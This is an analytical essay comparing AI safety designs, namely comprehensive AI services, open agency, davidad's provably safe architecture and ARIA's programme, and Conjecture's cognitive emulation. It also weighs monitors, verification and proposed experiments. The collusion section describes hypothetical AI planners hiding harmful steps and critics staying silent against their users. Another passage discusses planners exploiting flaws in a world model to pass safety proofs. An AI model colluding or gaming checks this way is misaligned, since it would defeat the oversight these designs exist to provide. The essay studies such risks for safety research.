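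The record so far favours Gwern's argument about demand. It is more mixed on the argument about learning, because language models first became capable by predicting a fixed body of text, without choosing any of it. Gwern points out in a later note that GPT-3 still learned to imitate agents from text alone. This weakens a reassurance many readers took from CAIS. EA Forum's *Comprehensive AI Services* lists several responses from 2019, including an August review in which the blogger Scott Alexander stressed that a superintelligent translation app would still only translate. However, the model behind today's translation app can also draw up a plan if asked.

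### Whether one general system is cheaper

Ngo's broader objection was that powerful services are hard to make safe one by one, while weak services are hard to combine into anything that can compete with a unified agent. He thought people use mostly the same mental faculties for most tasks, so developers would save effort by building those faculties once.

Let S be the cost of building shared abilities, such as reading and common sense, and let c be the extra cost per task of preparing a system for N tasks.

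Separate systems: N(S + c)

One general system: S + Nc

If 50 tasks share knowledge that takes 100 units of work to learn, and each task takes 1 more unit of its own, then 50 separate systems take 5,050 units because each has to learn the shared knowledge again. One general system takes 150. If the tasks share almost nothing, the two approaches take about the same amount of work. Drexler leaned towards this second case, arguing that organic chemistry and customer relations have little knowledge in common. Pretraining has since shown that the amount of shared knowledge is very large.

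CAIS has a better answer than 50 isolated systems, however. Developers could build the shared abilities once, as a service that the others call on. The cost would then be

S + N(c + i)

where i is the cost of passing work between services, including whatever gets lost on the way. If i is 1, the total is 200, which is close to the general system. If i is 20, it is 1,150.

Ngo mostly argues that i is large. While writing his comments, he had to keep an overall impression of Drexler's ideas in mind and revise it as he went, and he couldn't see how one service would hold that impression while another did the writing. He also objected to requiring that people specify each module's role, or even understand it, because systems that learn their own internal divisions were already doing better than systems with human-made ones. He had no objection to modules themselves.

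Drexler had some evidence that dividing labour helps. He cited a 2017 translation system with thousands of small "expert" networks and a component that sends each fragment of a sentence to a few of them. The design allowed up to a thousandfold increase in the model's capacity. But the experts formed inside a single trained system and specialised in peculiar features of text that no engineer had chosen. The example supports both specialisation and Ngo's doubts about roles that people can name.

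Ngo added that the services would need an overseer to coordinate them, and that it would need a broad understanding of the world and enough time to carry out complex plans. This overseer could become the kind of agent that CAIS was meant to avoid. He guessed that Drexler would propose building the overseer from bounded services too, which again raises the question of how large i is.

Other readers were also unsure about competitiveness. Rohin Shah's *Comprehensive AI Services as General Intelligence* summarized the 210-page report and introduced many people to it. Shah took the model seriously, but in the discussion that followed he said unified agents seemed to work better.

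Ngo was right that shared abilities would favour general systems. He also reported that many machine-learning researchers expected superhuman AI to come from agents trained by reinforcement learning in simulated worlds, but the general models that followed learned mainly by predicting text.

### What a prototype could have settled

A team in 2019 could have compared linked services with a single network on unfamiliar tasks, giving each the same total computation. The team could also have planted misuses, such as a request for a toxin inside a drug project, and checked how often a monitor noticed them. To build the system, the team would have had to define "service", a term that Ngo found too fuzzy to apply to much more powerful AI.

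The services might well have won a comparison with GPT-2, since specialised systems still easily beat it at translation and summarising. But that result would have been misleading, because their advantage shrank rapidly as general models grew. Only repeated tests with larger models would have shown this trend, and their results would have counted against the part of CAIS that Drexler later corrected.

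A small prototype could have tested part of the overseer problem by showing whether a coordinator made of short, bounded tasks could manage a long project. But it couldn't have shown how a far more capable coordinator would behave, or whether many harmless services might together start to act like an agent, a possibility Drexler wanted people to study.

Several objections were about people and markets, and no prototype could have answered them. Customers might want agents even if services worked just as well. A company or an army might remove human decision-makers to get ahead of a rival, and dangerous services might arrive before protective ones. Drexler himself thought somebody would probably build all-purpose agents unless others prevented it, and that CAIS would make them easier to build. Ngo expected such agents to overtake the services eventually and didn't trust global coordination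 to stop them.

By 2023, an experimenter no longer needed to build dozens of specialised networks, because copies of one general model could fill all the roles. The experimenter could give those copies separate jobs and limited permissions, then test whether this was safer than letting a single copy do everything. Drexler's open agency model, which he was developing by then, starts from the possibility of dividing work this way.

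## Open agency as a division of roles and as a verified design

The two designs called open agency need different kinds of evidence. For Drexler's open agency model, the evidence must show that dividing work among roles catches enough mistakes to justify the extra resources it takes. Davidad's Open Agency Architecture (OAA) requires a proof that an AI's policy, its rule for choosing actions, stays safe within a formal model of the world.

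### Drexler's division of roles

Suppose a regional government wants an emergency radio network. Drexler gives deploying a communication system as one example of work that suits his model, because it takes many skills and a long time. Officials write a prompt describing what they need, with a budget and a deadline, and give it to several generative models. These produce many different plans, most of which the officials never read. Other AI systems, which had no part in writing the plans, compare them. One might check radio coverage in the valleys while another works out what happens if a mast loses power.

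The officials then choose a plan and assign parts of it to task-focused agents, each with its own schedule and budget. The agents put up a few masts before anyone pays for the rest. Separate monitoring systems check how those masts perform, and the officials revise the plan.

Drexler expected this to be safer than a single agent partly because the goals and plans would be visible. A generator gets its goal as a prompt, so the officials can change the goal by changing the prompt. The generator also has to write out its plan for other systems to carry out, and people can often read the plan too. Because the agents work in small steps, a single error should do limited damage, so the components don't have to be perfectly trustworthy. Drexler suggested that methods like RLHF could fit models to their roles despite leaving some faults.

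He left out fast jobs such as driving, which a single agent can do efficiently and without much danger. For large projects, he wrote that merging all the roles into one opaque process would be costly and that "any gains in simplicity would be illusory", but he gave no figures. His evidence was that people already used AI with the roles divided for small tasks such as planning trips, and he described his article as an argument that the pattern scales.

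At the end of March 2023, about two weeks after GPT-4 appeared, Drexler published a follow-up on what he called role architectures, in which AI systems (possibly copies of one general model) do separate jobs with designated inputs and a limited set of actions. He thought chatbots were vulnerable largely because the whole public could type anything into them. A model that only criticises plans for radio networks gets far fewer unexpected inputs. The model also starts each job with no memory of earlier ones. Some jobs, such as adding to a library of engineering designs, do need lasting memory, and for those he wanted records that people could audit.

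The follow-up treated the generality that had undermined CAIS as an advantage. If one general model can do every job, adding a role may take no more than another prompt, and a cross-check requires computing time instead of another employee. Drexler anticipated an objection from the "bitter lesson", the observation that simple methods with more computation repeatedly outperform elaborate hand-built ones. He answered that the lesson concerns how developers build and train models and doesn't settle how people should organise work once a model exists. That distinction is fair, but organising work elaborately can also bring no gain over simply using more computation. The elaborate coding agents that Kapoor and colleagues tested did no better than a model that simply tried again.

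### Whether the parts would collude

None of this works if the AI systems collude against the people using them. Drexler argued in his 2019 report that people can readily prevent this, even when the systems are superintelligent, and he returned to the argument in 2022. He thought collusion would be fragile if the systems were diverse, critics competed to expose errors, and the systems had no shared memory in which to build up an understanding. A planner trying to hide a harmful step would then need every critic to stay silent, since a single critic reporting it could foil the plan, and the planner couldn't return the favour later.

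If each critic stays silent with probability s, independently of the others, the chance that all n of them stay silent is

P(all silent) = sⁿ

When s is 0.9, ten critics all stay silent 35 per cent of the time, and twenty do so 12 per cent of the time. When s is 0.5, ten critics all stay silent less than 0.1 per cent of the time.

But the formula assumes independence. With ten copies of one model, shared blind spots could keep the chance close to 90 per cent however many copies the officials pay for. The argument holds only if the models really differ, but the cheapest way to build a role architecture is to give one model ten prompts.

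Davidad found Drexler's argument that collusion is avoidable convincing, but thought avoiding it required careful design and large ensembles. He expected the probability of collusion in a contest between only two systems, such as a debate in front of a human judge, to approach 1 as the systems became more superintelligent. One of Drexler's readers objected that collusion could still happen even if it is avoidable in principle, so people might have only one chance to deploy a generally intelligent open agency, just as with a single agent.

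An experimenter in 2023 could have planted harmful steps in a few hundred plans, then compared ten copies of one model with ten critics built on several developers' models. This inexpensive test would have estimated s and shown how much the critics' mistakes overlapped, but it would have revealed much less about deliberate collusion.

### What Drexler's readers asked for

One reader commented on Drexler's article, "Where do you get your capabilities from?" The capabilities would come mostly from whichever models fill the roles, which makes the design hard to benchmark against language models.

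Another reader asked what the details added to "give an organization access to subhuman AI tools". Programmers were already using Codex, OpenAI's coding model, and the reader assumed that business people were using ChatGPT to brainstorm. A third reader, defending the design, replied that the tools would be superhuman. The questioner accepted this and asked again what the roles added. The defender answered only that the agents could easily be better than humans at their jobs, which is about the models rather than the roles.

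The defender said that querying many systems and comparing their answers would probably take 10 to 20 times as much hardware at the time of use, but would lower the risk of misbehaviour that could bankrupt a company. The market would be any use of AI where somebody faces consequences for mistakes. If performance is equal, this is an alignment tax of 10 to 20 by the definition used earlier. A bank might pay that for approving large transfers, but it would want to know how much the risk falls, and nobody in the discussion had an estimate.

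One reader, who had also heard Drexler present the model in person, doubted that most of the value came from choosing among many plans. A plan for an advanced task contains at least kilobytes of information. Even if people could compare four billion plans and pick the best, their choice would convey only 32 bits (four bytes) of information about what they want, because 2³² is about four billion. If they instead compared the plans two at a time, and the system used each answer to improve the next pair, they would give two billion bits while reading the same number of plans.

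The reader suggested giving selection less weight or replacing it with this kind of feedback. The criticism seems right, although the two-billion figure is an upper limit because many of the answers would be predictable. It also happens to favour the kind of feedback that RLHF uses.

The harshest reader said the proposal did not seem technically grounded and asked how it compared with single agents in terms of control theory, game theory and several other fields. Drexler had contrasted agents that may defend their goals with agencies that take goals as prompts. The reader pointed out that corporations and totalitarian regimes also have many parts, yet their goals are notoriously difficult to change. A system can also drift into harmful behavior even when every component behaves well. Time limits, budgets and human approval, which Drexler listed among the advantages of agencies, would also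 work on a single agent.

This last point matters most for any experiment, because the single agent would need the same limits before anyone could attribute any benefit to the separation of roles.

Some readers were persuaded without experiments. One thought the proposal "basically viable" and much more appealing than autonomous agents, mostly because they feared that successful autonomous agents would gently push humanity aside.

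### A design that depends on a proof

OAA keeps learning, planning and acting apart, and davidad pointed to MuZero as evidence that a system that does this can compete. MuZero is a Google DeepMind program that learns a model of a game and uses it to plan. He thought it could probably still beat GPT-4 at Go. He acknowledged that MuZero's developers hadn't trained its model of the game to be understandable, whereas OAA needs a world model that people fully understand.

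In OAA, AI services draft this model and people review it much as programmers review code. The modellers will be unsure of many probabilities, so the model contains a set of probability distributions instead of a single one. Davidad calls this approach infra-Bayesian. Other services then help people state, in the model's terms, which outcomes are unacceptable.

He wanted a conservative property that would limit some of the worst outcomes and guarantee a minimum, such as enough resources for everyone to maintain at least their previous standard of living. He didn't try to make it capture everything people value. His precedent was law, which draws increasingly formal lines around things that definitely count as bad.

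Reinforcement learning searches for policies that do well inside the model, while a simulator looks for ways each policy could go wrong. Before anyone deploys a policy π, a checking program has to prove that

P_m(unacceptable outcome | π) ≤ ε, for every m in M

where M is the set of distributions in the model and ε is the agreed limit. A further program looks for a fair compromise between the people affected, who then receive a report and decide together whether to go ahead.

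A storm tank is a simple example. Its water level starts at 5 and moves up or down by one each hour. The tank overflows at 10, and the job ends when the level reaches 0. The engineers know only that, with the pump at full power, the chance of a rise, p, is between 10 and 20 per cent. They want the chance of an overflow to be below 0.2 per cent.

To prove this, an AI proposes a danger score for each level x:

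V(x) = 4^(x − 10)

The score is 1 at an overflow, and each level down divides it by four. After an hour, its expected value is

p · 4V + (1 − p) · V/4 = V · (0.25 + 3.75p)

If p is at most 0.2, the bracket is at most 1, so the score never rises on average. It starts at 4^(−5), or 1/1,024, and an overflow would bring it to 1. If the chance of an overflow were greater than 1 in 1,024, the average score would end up higher than it started. The chance of an overflow is therefore at most 0.1 per cent for any value of p in the range.

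Finding a score that works may take a clever search, but checking one is easy and doesn't require trusting whatever found it. Davidad relied heavily on this. The AI systems doing the search could affect how long a proof took, but they couldn't make a false proof pass the check.

A policy that saved electricity by running the pump at half power might raise the upper end of the range for p to 40 per cent. The chance of an overflow could then be about 12 per cent, and the checker would reject the policy.

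The guarantee covers only values of p within the assumed range. If real storms push p to 30 per cent at full power, the proof is still mathematically valid, but the tank overflows 1.4 per cent of the time, more than fourteen times the proved limit. The engineers could allow for any p up to 50 per cent, but then the worst-case chance of an overflow is 50 per cent, and even full power fails the test. OAA needs a set of models wide enough to include something close to reality and narrow enough for useful policies to pass. The tank has one uncertain number, whereas davidad wanted to model enough of the world to end the period of acute danger from AI.

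He stated the conditions for success as hypotheses. People would have to be able to build and understand an accurate enough model, find properties sufficient for safety, and limit a policy's lifetime so that it didn't lock in the future. They would also need a checker that could handle the policies soon enough to matter. He believed that if any of these hypotheses were false, people would notice before deployment, and the plan would fail without causing a catastrophe. That seems right for a checker that is too slow, but it is less convincing for an inaccurate world model, because the engineers with the wrong range for p would see a valid proof and no sign of the error.

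### The component that does the thinking

Davidad published a reply to objections he expected from Nate Soares. The main one was that dividing an AI system into compartments doesn't solve the alignment problem, because at least one compartment must be intelligent enough to do the hard part, and that compartment would still have to be made safe.

Davidad agreed that one compartment would hold most of the intelligence, and placed it in the planning stage, where he said formal specifications and model-checking would direct it toward the right objective. He also accepted that OAA would "route around the central problem" if the central problem was building an AI to which humanity could happily defer forever. He thought solving that problem would be necessary in the long run, but he offered OAA as a stopgap because he expected powerful AI to arrive first.

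A reader replied that the central problem was the less ambitious one of building a system that gains a lot of understanding people don't have, enough to achieve something impressive in the real world, without killing people. The reader guessed that the system would gain this understanding in the learning stage, before there was any policy to check. Davidad answered that the learning stage would mostly consolidate existing science. The superhuman ingenuity would go into engineering, and the proof would cover it because engineering belongs to the planning stage.

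Even there, the planner's search makes the proof less reliable, so a better planner needs a more accurate world model. If one policy in 1,000 exploits an error in the model, and such policies score especially well in the model, someone who draws ten policies at random has about a 1 per cent chance of drawing one of them. A planner that searches a million policies will find roughly 1,000 of them and rank them at the top.

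Another reader, summarising part of the plan, listed this pressure as an obvious difficulty and suspected that finding a suitable policy is "essentially the task of building and aligning an AGI". The hoped-for defence is that for any harmful plan, at least one model in the set will reveal the harm, so the plan fails the worst-case test. The reader thought that if this worked at all, there should be "a much smaller example of it working", probably even a toy one. He or she reported that davidad agreed and had it on his list of things to demonstrate.

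The reader wanted a case where only policies showing a new, milder kind of optimisation would pass. The storm tank wouldn't satisfy this request, because nothing in it tries to get around the proof. Someone else called the whole plan far too ambitious and recommended learning to steer much simpler worlds before the real one. Davidad agreed with that too.

### From a roadmap to a £59 million programme

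Several people tried to bring open agency closer to a working system. In May 2023, a roadmap for a collaborative prototype of OAA appeared on LessWrong. That August, Brendon Wong argued for "safety-first" architectures, in which developers would build safety into the structure of AI agents, including those made from language models. The Gaia Network, proposed in December, was meant as a practical, incremental route to OAA. All three were plans or arguments, and none came with a test against a standard model.

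OAA itself received much more funding. The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British government body that funds risky research, appointed davidad as a programme director and committed £59 million to Safeguarded AI. In his original thesis for the programme, published in early 2024, he aimed to show that frontier AI could do valuable work in safety-critical settings under mathematical guarantees. He also wanted to build agreement that powerful AI should act only through a "gatekeeper", a system that verifies what the AI proposes to do.

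OAA attracted more money than most safety research gets when it was still a written design with no prototype, and much of that money was for building a demonstration. This weakens the claim that OAA stalled because nobody had shown it working.

ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* programme began in mid-2024 with three parts, which would build mathematical tools, develop AI that could use them, and apply the results to physical systems such as energy networks. Its funding page describes the machine-learning part as an £18 million award to a single non-profit, after a first phase in which up to five teams spent three and a half months preparing proposals, but ARIA never made the award.

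In ARIA's interview *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (November 2025), davidad explained why. Each frontier model of the past year had been more capable than he expected. He now thought many of the abilities the programme needed would soon arrive by default, which made a dedicated team much less valuable. Shortly before applications closed, he told colleagues that he would more likely than not select nobody. ARIA's chief technology officer asked, "What if we just stop it right now?", and they agreed to stop.

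ARIA then changed its plan for applications. It had wanted to demonstrate a way of deploying AI that would be much less risky than a general chat interface. According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* overview page, the original plan assumed that developers might not make high-risk AI openly available, and that assumption proved wrong. ARIA let the first round of physical projects finish, dropped the second and turned to cybersecurity.

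| Part of the programme | Original plan | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Tooling | Languages and software for world models, specifications and proofs | Larger budget and wider scope; still in development |
| Machine learning | £18m for a non-profit to develop AI that uses the tools | Cancelled |
| Applications | Safeguarded AI for physical systems and other critical work | Second physical phase dropped; £22m for eight cybersecurity projects |

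Nora Ammann, who succeeded davidad as programme director, set out the new direction in May 2026. In *Safeguarded AI*, she says that the £18 million went to the tools instead. She also says that timely international agreement on gatekeepers had become less likely, so the programme would focus on making society more resilient. Her version of the toolkit is for many AI agents working in parallel and would store only theorems that a proof checker had accepted.

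By late November 2026 ARIA was still building and testing this toolkit. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* lists 22 theory projects, of which 15 were active and seven had closed. Together they are supposed to produce a dissertation-length definition of the languages for world models, specifications and proofs. One group was working on supermartingale certificates, the kind of danger score in the storm tank example. An applied team studying drug supply chains had interviewed more than 80 people in the industry and built mathematical models of the chains.

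These are parts of OAA, but ARIA cancelled the stages meant to train an AI to work with such models and to extend the trials on physical systems. OAA's central promise therefore still lacked a comparable demonstration. ARIA said that general models had improved so quickly that a specialised system no longer seemed worth building. Its stated reasons had little to do with any failure of the mathematics.

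### Proofs about code and proofs about the world

Cybersecurity suited ARIA partly because verified software had already withstood determined attacks by professional testers on real vehicles, including a manned helicopter, in a DARPA programme called HACMS. The obstacle was the amount of labour verification required. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* (2026), a call for cybersecurity proposals, puts the work of verifying seL4, the small core of an operating system, at about 27 person-years for 9,300 lines of code, or roughly 340 lines per person per year.

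Language models have since made such proofs much easier to produce. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes how its model Claude, in collaboration with the company Theorem, proved security properties for 123 open-source libraries. The proofs show, for instance, that certain test programs built from a library can't crash with a memory error on any input up to a set size. Claude also found bugs that people had missed for years. Smith (2026), in *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs to Verify 123 Open Source Libraries*, reports a total that averages almost 1.5 million lines per library, which a proof checker can check even though no one will read them.

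A month later, *Formal Verification of the Signal Protocol Using AI* (Schneier, 2026) quoted a report on similar work at Google DeepMind. In four weeks, researchers there used AI to prove several security guarantees of the Signal protocol, which encrypts messages in Signal and WhatsApp. They found no new flaws in the parts they examined. The same system correctly identified known flaws in old versions, which is useful evidence that it doesn't approve everything.

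This supports davidad's hypothesis that a capable but untrusted AI system can do the proof search his plan needs. Such systems now exist for software, but proving properties of a neural network that controls a power grid is a different and harder task.

The world model differs from a program, which is a finite object that somebody wrote and which runs on a machine designed to follow definite rules. A program's verifier can work on the same code that will run. ARIA makes a similar point about cyberattacks that consist only of sending data to a computer, where the possible behaviour is bounded and people could in principle describe all of it. To keep it bounded, ARIA excludes attacks that trick an employee, exploit a badly configured system or measure physical side effects of the hardware. Even with these exclusions, gaps remain because the rules for a processor often exist only as hundreds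 of pages of ambiguous prose.

A drug supply chain or a storm has no such boundary. The verifier has to work on a description, and no proof can establish that the description includes everything important. A proof that the software always switches the pump on at level 5 doesn't establish that the tank won't overflow, because that also depends on the rain and on whether the flood has cut off the electricity. Davidad once made this argument himself against the computer scientist Stuart Russell's plans for provably beneficial AI. He later came to think that people could plausibly describe the world well enough, provided the descriptions included their own uncertainty.

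Even specifications for code can be wrong. ARIA's cybersecurity teams work in eight-week cycles, and in the seventh week an independent team tries to break whatever they have just proved secure. For systems that act in the physical world, Ammann proposes a monitor that checks incoming observations against the model. In the tank example, if the monitor recorded the level rising in 30 of 100 hours, there would be good reason to doubt the engineers' limit of 20 per cent, since a result that high would occur only about 1 per cent of the time if the limit were right. But collecting that evidence would take 100 hours. A town can accept that delay for a storm tank, but the disasters that OAA was designed to prevent might happen only once.

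## Cognitive emulation and the system that was not shown

Conjecture wanted people to understand the AI itself, whereas Davidad was willing to let an AI that nobody understood search for a policy, because a separate program would check the result. In its cognitive emulation proposal (CoEm), Conjecture aimed to build systems whose limits people could predict, and left the harder problem of giving an AI the right values for later. It hoped these limited systems could then do much of the research needed to make stronger ones safe.

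### Copying the reasoning and not the brain

An older idea is to simulate a particular person's physical brain. The economist Robin Hanson calls such a simulation an "em". Trusting an em means trusting the copying process. An accurate copy should act like the person, but its inner workings would be no better understood than the person's were.

Cognitive emulation (CoEm) would copy the steps of human thought. Conjecture used "emulation" roughly as computer scientists do, to mean one machine reproducing what another does, even if their circuits differ. A CoEm system could run on neural networks or ordinary code, as long as it produced what a human line of thought would produce and did nothing else that was hidden.

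Conjecture accepted that useful systems would still need some "Magic", its word for computation that nobody understands, but wanted developers to use as little as possible and keep track of where it was. It modeled this approach on Rust, a programming language that prevents certain memory errors by default. Programmers who need to bypass those protections must mark the code "unsafe", so reviewers know where to look.

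An insurer, for example, might build a four-step system for storm claims. A language model extracts the date of the damage from the claimant's letter. Ordinary code checks that the policy covered that date. A language model then judges whether the photographs fit the description, and ordinary code calculates the payment.

Two of these steps contain Magic. The step that reads the letter is easy to constrain because the program can refuse anything except a date, so the worst outcome is a wrong date. The step that judges the photographs is harder to constrain because most of the thinking happens there. If that step is marked, the insurer knows where to look but still has no explanation of how the model reached its judgement.

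Conjecture's best-known example is chess. Conjecture wanted a system that plays well for the same reasons people do. A person might move a knight because it attacks the queen and blocks a check, while a program might find the same move by comparing millions of positions. Someone who knows how people think about chess can predict only the person's behaviour in an unfamiliar position.

One commenter on Conjecture's proposal, a chess player rated about 1400, thought this misdescribed how people play. The commenter did look a few moves ahead, but found good moves mostly through an intuition built over many puzzles and games, which they couldn't put into words. AlphaZero, the DeepMind program that learned chess by playing against itself, seemed to them to play much the same way.

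If the reader is right, a system that plays chess for human reasons needs a large amount of Magic. Conjecture itself counted much of human intuition as Magic, so its aims of making a system human-like and making it understandable conflict. A CoEm could be limited to the reasoning that people can put into words, but then someone would have to find out how much ability was left. Testing a prototype could have shown this, at least for chess.

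Conjecture also used chess to explain why it expected its own route to general AI to be slower. Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat the world champion in 1997, took a great deal of specialised human work and was far weaker than AlphaZero, which is in some ways simpler. The comparison amounts to admitting an alignment tax, possibly a large one, though Conjecture gave no figure.

### The human range as a safety limit

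Laws and workplace rules rely on unwritten limits on what people can do. A dishonest employee can't read every file in the building in an afternoon or persuade everyone they meet. Conjecture wanted AI to stay within such limits so that existing safeguards would keep working. It claimed only that society has long experience of how people fail, not that people are reliably good.

Conjecture also observed that people are fairly easy to redirect. Employers can pay them to do many kinds of work, and speedrunners, who race through video games, put enormous effort into lowering an arbitrary number. Conjecture expected developers to be able to copy this flexibility without most human emotions and desires, but it gave little argument that the two could be separated so easily.

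Conjecture derived a test from this. Anyone should be able to replace the people in a scheme with CoEms without breaking the scheme or greatly changing its behaviour. Conjecture called this a good way to tell a real CoEm from a slightly fancier version of the AI it feared.

Suppose a company has a clerk who checks every invoice and an auditor who reviews the clerk's work once a month. The clerk checks 40 invoices a day and wrongly approves one in 1,000, so the auditor has roughly one mistake a month to find. A CoEm with the same error rate, working at the clerk's pace, passes the test. At a thousand times the pace, it wrongly approves about 40 invoices a day, and about 800 bad payments go out before the monthly review. The developers therefore also have to limit speed and the number of copies, because human-like reasoning alone isn't enough to pass.

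Those limits make it unclear how useful CoEms would be. One reader said that a single human-level system running at human speed offers little that a company couldn't get by hiring someone. A thousand of them running a thousand times faster would be a completely different system, and the reader saw no plan for making it safe. A cheap artificial clerk would still have commercial value, but Conjecture wanted CoEms to speed up safety research enough to get humanity through a dangerous period. It's hard to see how they could do that without being much faster or much more numerous than the researchers they replaced.

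Another reader pointed out that nobody knows where the human range ends. People were bad at arithmetic until they invented positional numerals, and then became surprisingly good at it. Still, someone liked the limit because they thought it would make a simple law that AI may do nothing you couldn't pay an employee to do.

The replacement test was also the easiest part of the proposal to turn into an experiment. A team could have planted faulty invoices in a scheme like the one above and put a person, a CoEm and an ordinary language model in the clerk's place in turn. It could then have measured both ability and safety by recording how many faulty invoices got through, how much work was done per hour and how many mistakes the auditor could trace.

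### The case for secrecy and its price

Conjecture said it withheld the technical details because of the race among developers. It wanted CoEm's developers to understand how abilities arise so that they could add them deliberately and stop at the human level. Conjecture didn't explain how the details would help a competitor, but a competitor with the same understanding could plausibly keep adding abilities past that level.

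One reader asked why Conjecture wouldn't want everyone to have its methods if they were for controlling powerful AI. This objection would be decisive if Conjecture were hiding a safety device that developers could attach to any model. It is weaker against CoEm, because knowing how to limit the system may be the same as knowing how to make it work.

The company kept its work secret, though, so outsiders had nothing to test, and even sympathetic readers couldn't work out what it was doing. One guessed that the plan was to study the parts of language models and explain them until little Magic remained. This reader had closely examined only one result of this kind, and it showed a clear match only for a single-layer network solving linear problems, which is far simpler than a language model.

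A company can keep its method secret and still change the industry if it builds the best product. That strategy suits a company that expects to be ahead, but Conjecture expected to be slower. A slower company needs other people to choose its system because it is safe, or governments to require it, and both would want evidence of that safety.

Conjecture could have shared evidence about the system without publishing everything. It had already trusted external reviewers with the post before publishing it. Under a confidentiality agreement, it could have let a few outsiders run a CoEm and a standard model on their own tasks and inspect the steps. A published summary of the results would have given rivals little help.

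### Competitiveness, wishes and long shots

The most useful question from a reader of Conjecture's cognitive emulation (CoEm) proposal was whether CoEm would compete with end-to-end deep learning, in which training shapes one network to do the whole job. The reader also asked two follow-up questions that the proposal didn't answer: whether users would prefer CoEm if it did compete and, if it didn't, whether the plan was for lawmakers to ban everything that lacked CoEm's benefits.

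One reader expected a CoEm to be harder to build than any general AI because it wasn't what everyone else was working on. It also seemed similar to the kind of AI researchers had tried to build before deep learning, and they had succeeded only after switching to Magic. The difficulty would matter less to a company that only wanted to automate ordinary office work.

The harshest complaints were about missing content. One person said the text "sounds like a wish to me, not like a research agenda", since anyone who knew how to make human-like systems without Magic would already have solved much of the alignment problem. Another called it a list of things one would want from safe AI, without the "how". This criticism is fair as a description of the published text. Conjecture may have had a method that it kept secret, but readers had no way to tell.

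A reader with a background in neuroscience liked the approach but expected it to take 10 to 15 years, and thought ordinary machine learning would become catastrophically dangerous within about five. The reader was unsure but estimated that doing it in two or three years would take hundreds or thousands of people and at least hundreds of millions of dollars. The reader guessed that Conjecture had a handful of people and a few million dollars.

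Conjecture had at least 22 employees by mid-2023 and backing from well-known technology investors. Two of its founders, Connor Leahy and Sid Black, had helped start EleutherAI, which built some of the earliest open language models in the style of GPT-3. Conjecture therefore had people who knew how to build and run the standard system that a CoEm would have to be compared with.

Another person replied to the worry about time by citing the sequencing of the human genome, in which a rival project began nearly seven years after the first, used a different technology and finished at about the same time. The example is encouraging for latecomers, but that rival had a faster method, whereas Conjecture had said its own method was slower.

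The best defence came from a reader who admired the proposal for being "not obviously bad, and really different from other approaches". Replying to someone who preferred small components that other groups could add to their own systems, the reader argued that nobody knew how to align advanced AI and that researchers tend to neglect projects that will probably achieve little but might succeed spectacularly. This is a good reason to fund a prototype, but not for a developer to adopt the design before one exists.

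### A product without published results

By July 2023 Conjecture was describing CoEm as something businesses could use. Conjecture's *An introduction to Cognitive Emulation* (2023) proposed libraries of small routines, each automating a piece of human reasoning, with language models used "sparingly" and trained for specific tasks. A larger system, supervised by a person, would build a new routine whenever no existing one could handle a task. Users would be able to read and correct the steps.

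This resembles Drexler's service that develops new services, with the added requirement that people can follow each service's reasoning. Conjecture said that, to its knowledge, no other architecture both limited a system's abilities and made it reason in ways people could understand. It invited visitors to request a demonstration, so prospective customers may have seen a working system, but it published no test results with the invitation.

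In a later update looking ahead to 2024, Conjecture reported that it was working with its first enterprise customers and promised that if a CoEm could do a task once, it could do it "arbitrarily many times without fault". Ordinary code can come close to this when it receives the same input each time, but a step that uses a language model keeps receiving new inputs and may fail on one of them.

One success is very little evidence of reliability, because a system that fails on a tenth of its tasks will still succeed on its first attempt nine times in ten. To be 95 per cent confident that the failure rate is below 1 per cent, a tester needs about 300 independent runs without a failure. A customer could have completed these runs for a short office task in a day or two, and the result would have been worth publishing.

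### The roadmap of December 2024

On 2 December 2024, Leahy, then Conjecture's chief executive, and his co-founder Gabriel Alfour set out a much longer plan in *A Roadmap for Cognitive Software and A Humanist Future of AI*, which treated AI as a software problem. They retold a former Oracle employee's story about the company's database, whose millions of lines of code were so tangled that any change required millions of tests. They wrote that AI was worse because developers didn't even have code to read.

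Conjecture had a low opinion of the usual evaluations for the same reason. Nobody can isolate and test one part of a neural network the way a programmer can test a single function. Improving a model's score on one evaluation often lowers its score on another, and developers can't predict when. This is a serious criticism of benchmarks, and it may help explain why the roadmap reports none. But engineers who make software more reliable can usually count the failures before and after a change, and Conjecture could have reported such a count without relying on any benchmark.

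| Phase | Subject | Position in December 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Tactics, a platform for building AI applications | Open for outsiders to try |
| 2 | CTAC, a programming language for working with language models | Usable on Tactics; an early proof of concept |
| 3 | Combining many small, readable programs | Some debugging tools built but not released |
| 4 | Teaching a model chosen facts and predicting the effects | Internal research |
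| 5 | Cognitive emulation | Some work done; method still undisclosed |

Conjecture built Tactics first because its researchers had lost more time to databases, logins and servers than to bad ideas. A user could write a one-line request to a language model, such as one for a random fluffy mammal, and Tactics would turn it into a service that other programs could call. Users could switch between model providers, so the intelligence came from language models that other companies had trained.

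CTAC, short for Cognitive Tactics, was inspired by Ltac, a small language for directing the proof checker Coq. Ltac has a command, "try", that attempts a step and restores the previous state if the step fails. Programs built on language models need something similar. If a model stops halfway through updating a customer's records, the program should be able to undo the changes it made. In most languages, programmers have to write the code for this themselves.

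Leahy and Alfour imagined further commands that would have a program comment on its own recent steps or turn a successful run into a reusable routine. They said CTAC was "far, far from feature complete".

The third phase was about breadth, which Conjecture called horizontal scaling. A developer might add dozens of simple abilities to a system and find that the whole had become impossible to follow. Conjecture wanted to prevent this with better debugging tools and measures of complexity that would warn developers early. The motivating example was Voyager, an agent that plays Minecraft.

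Some of what a model learns, such as a writing style or a fact it needs in everything it does, doesn't break down into readable programs. For these cases, the fourth phase would change the model itself, one piece of knowledge at a time. The developers would add each piece, check what else had changed, and undo the addition if the model had drawn an unwanted conclusion from it. Leahy and Alfour gave the example of a model that learns human psychology from programmers' code comments.

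An existing model contains too much for anyone to catalogue, so the ideal starting point would be an "Empty Language Model". Its developers would train it on patterns without facts, then add facts one by one. It isn't clear that patterns and facts can be separated, and the two men called the idea speculative. They also said it was too expensive for Conjecture and invited funders to get in touch. Meanwhile, the company was fine-tuning existing models. It reported significant progress with this approach and thought it knew "how to get all the way".

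The researchers could have tested that last claim with fairly little work. They could have taught a small public model ten invented facts, written down in advance which of its other answers would change, and published how often they were right, using a standard fine-tuning method as the comparison.

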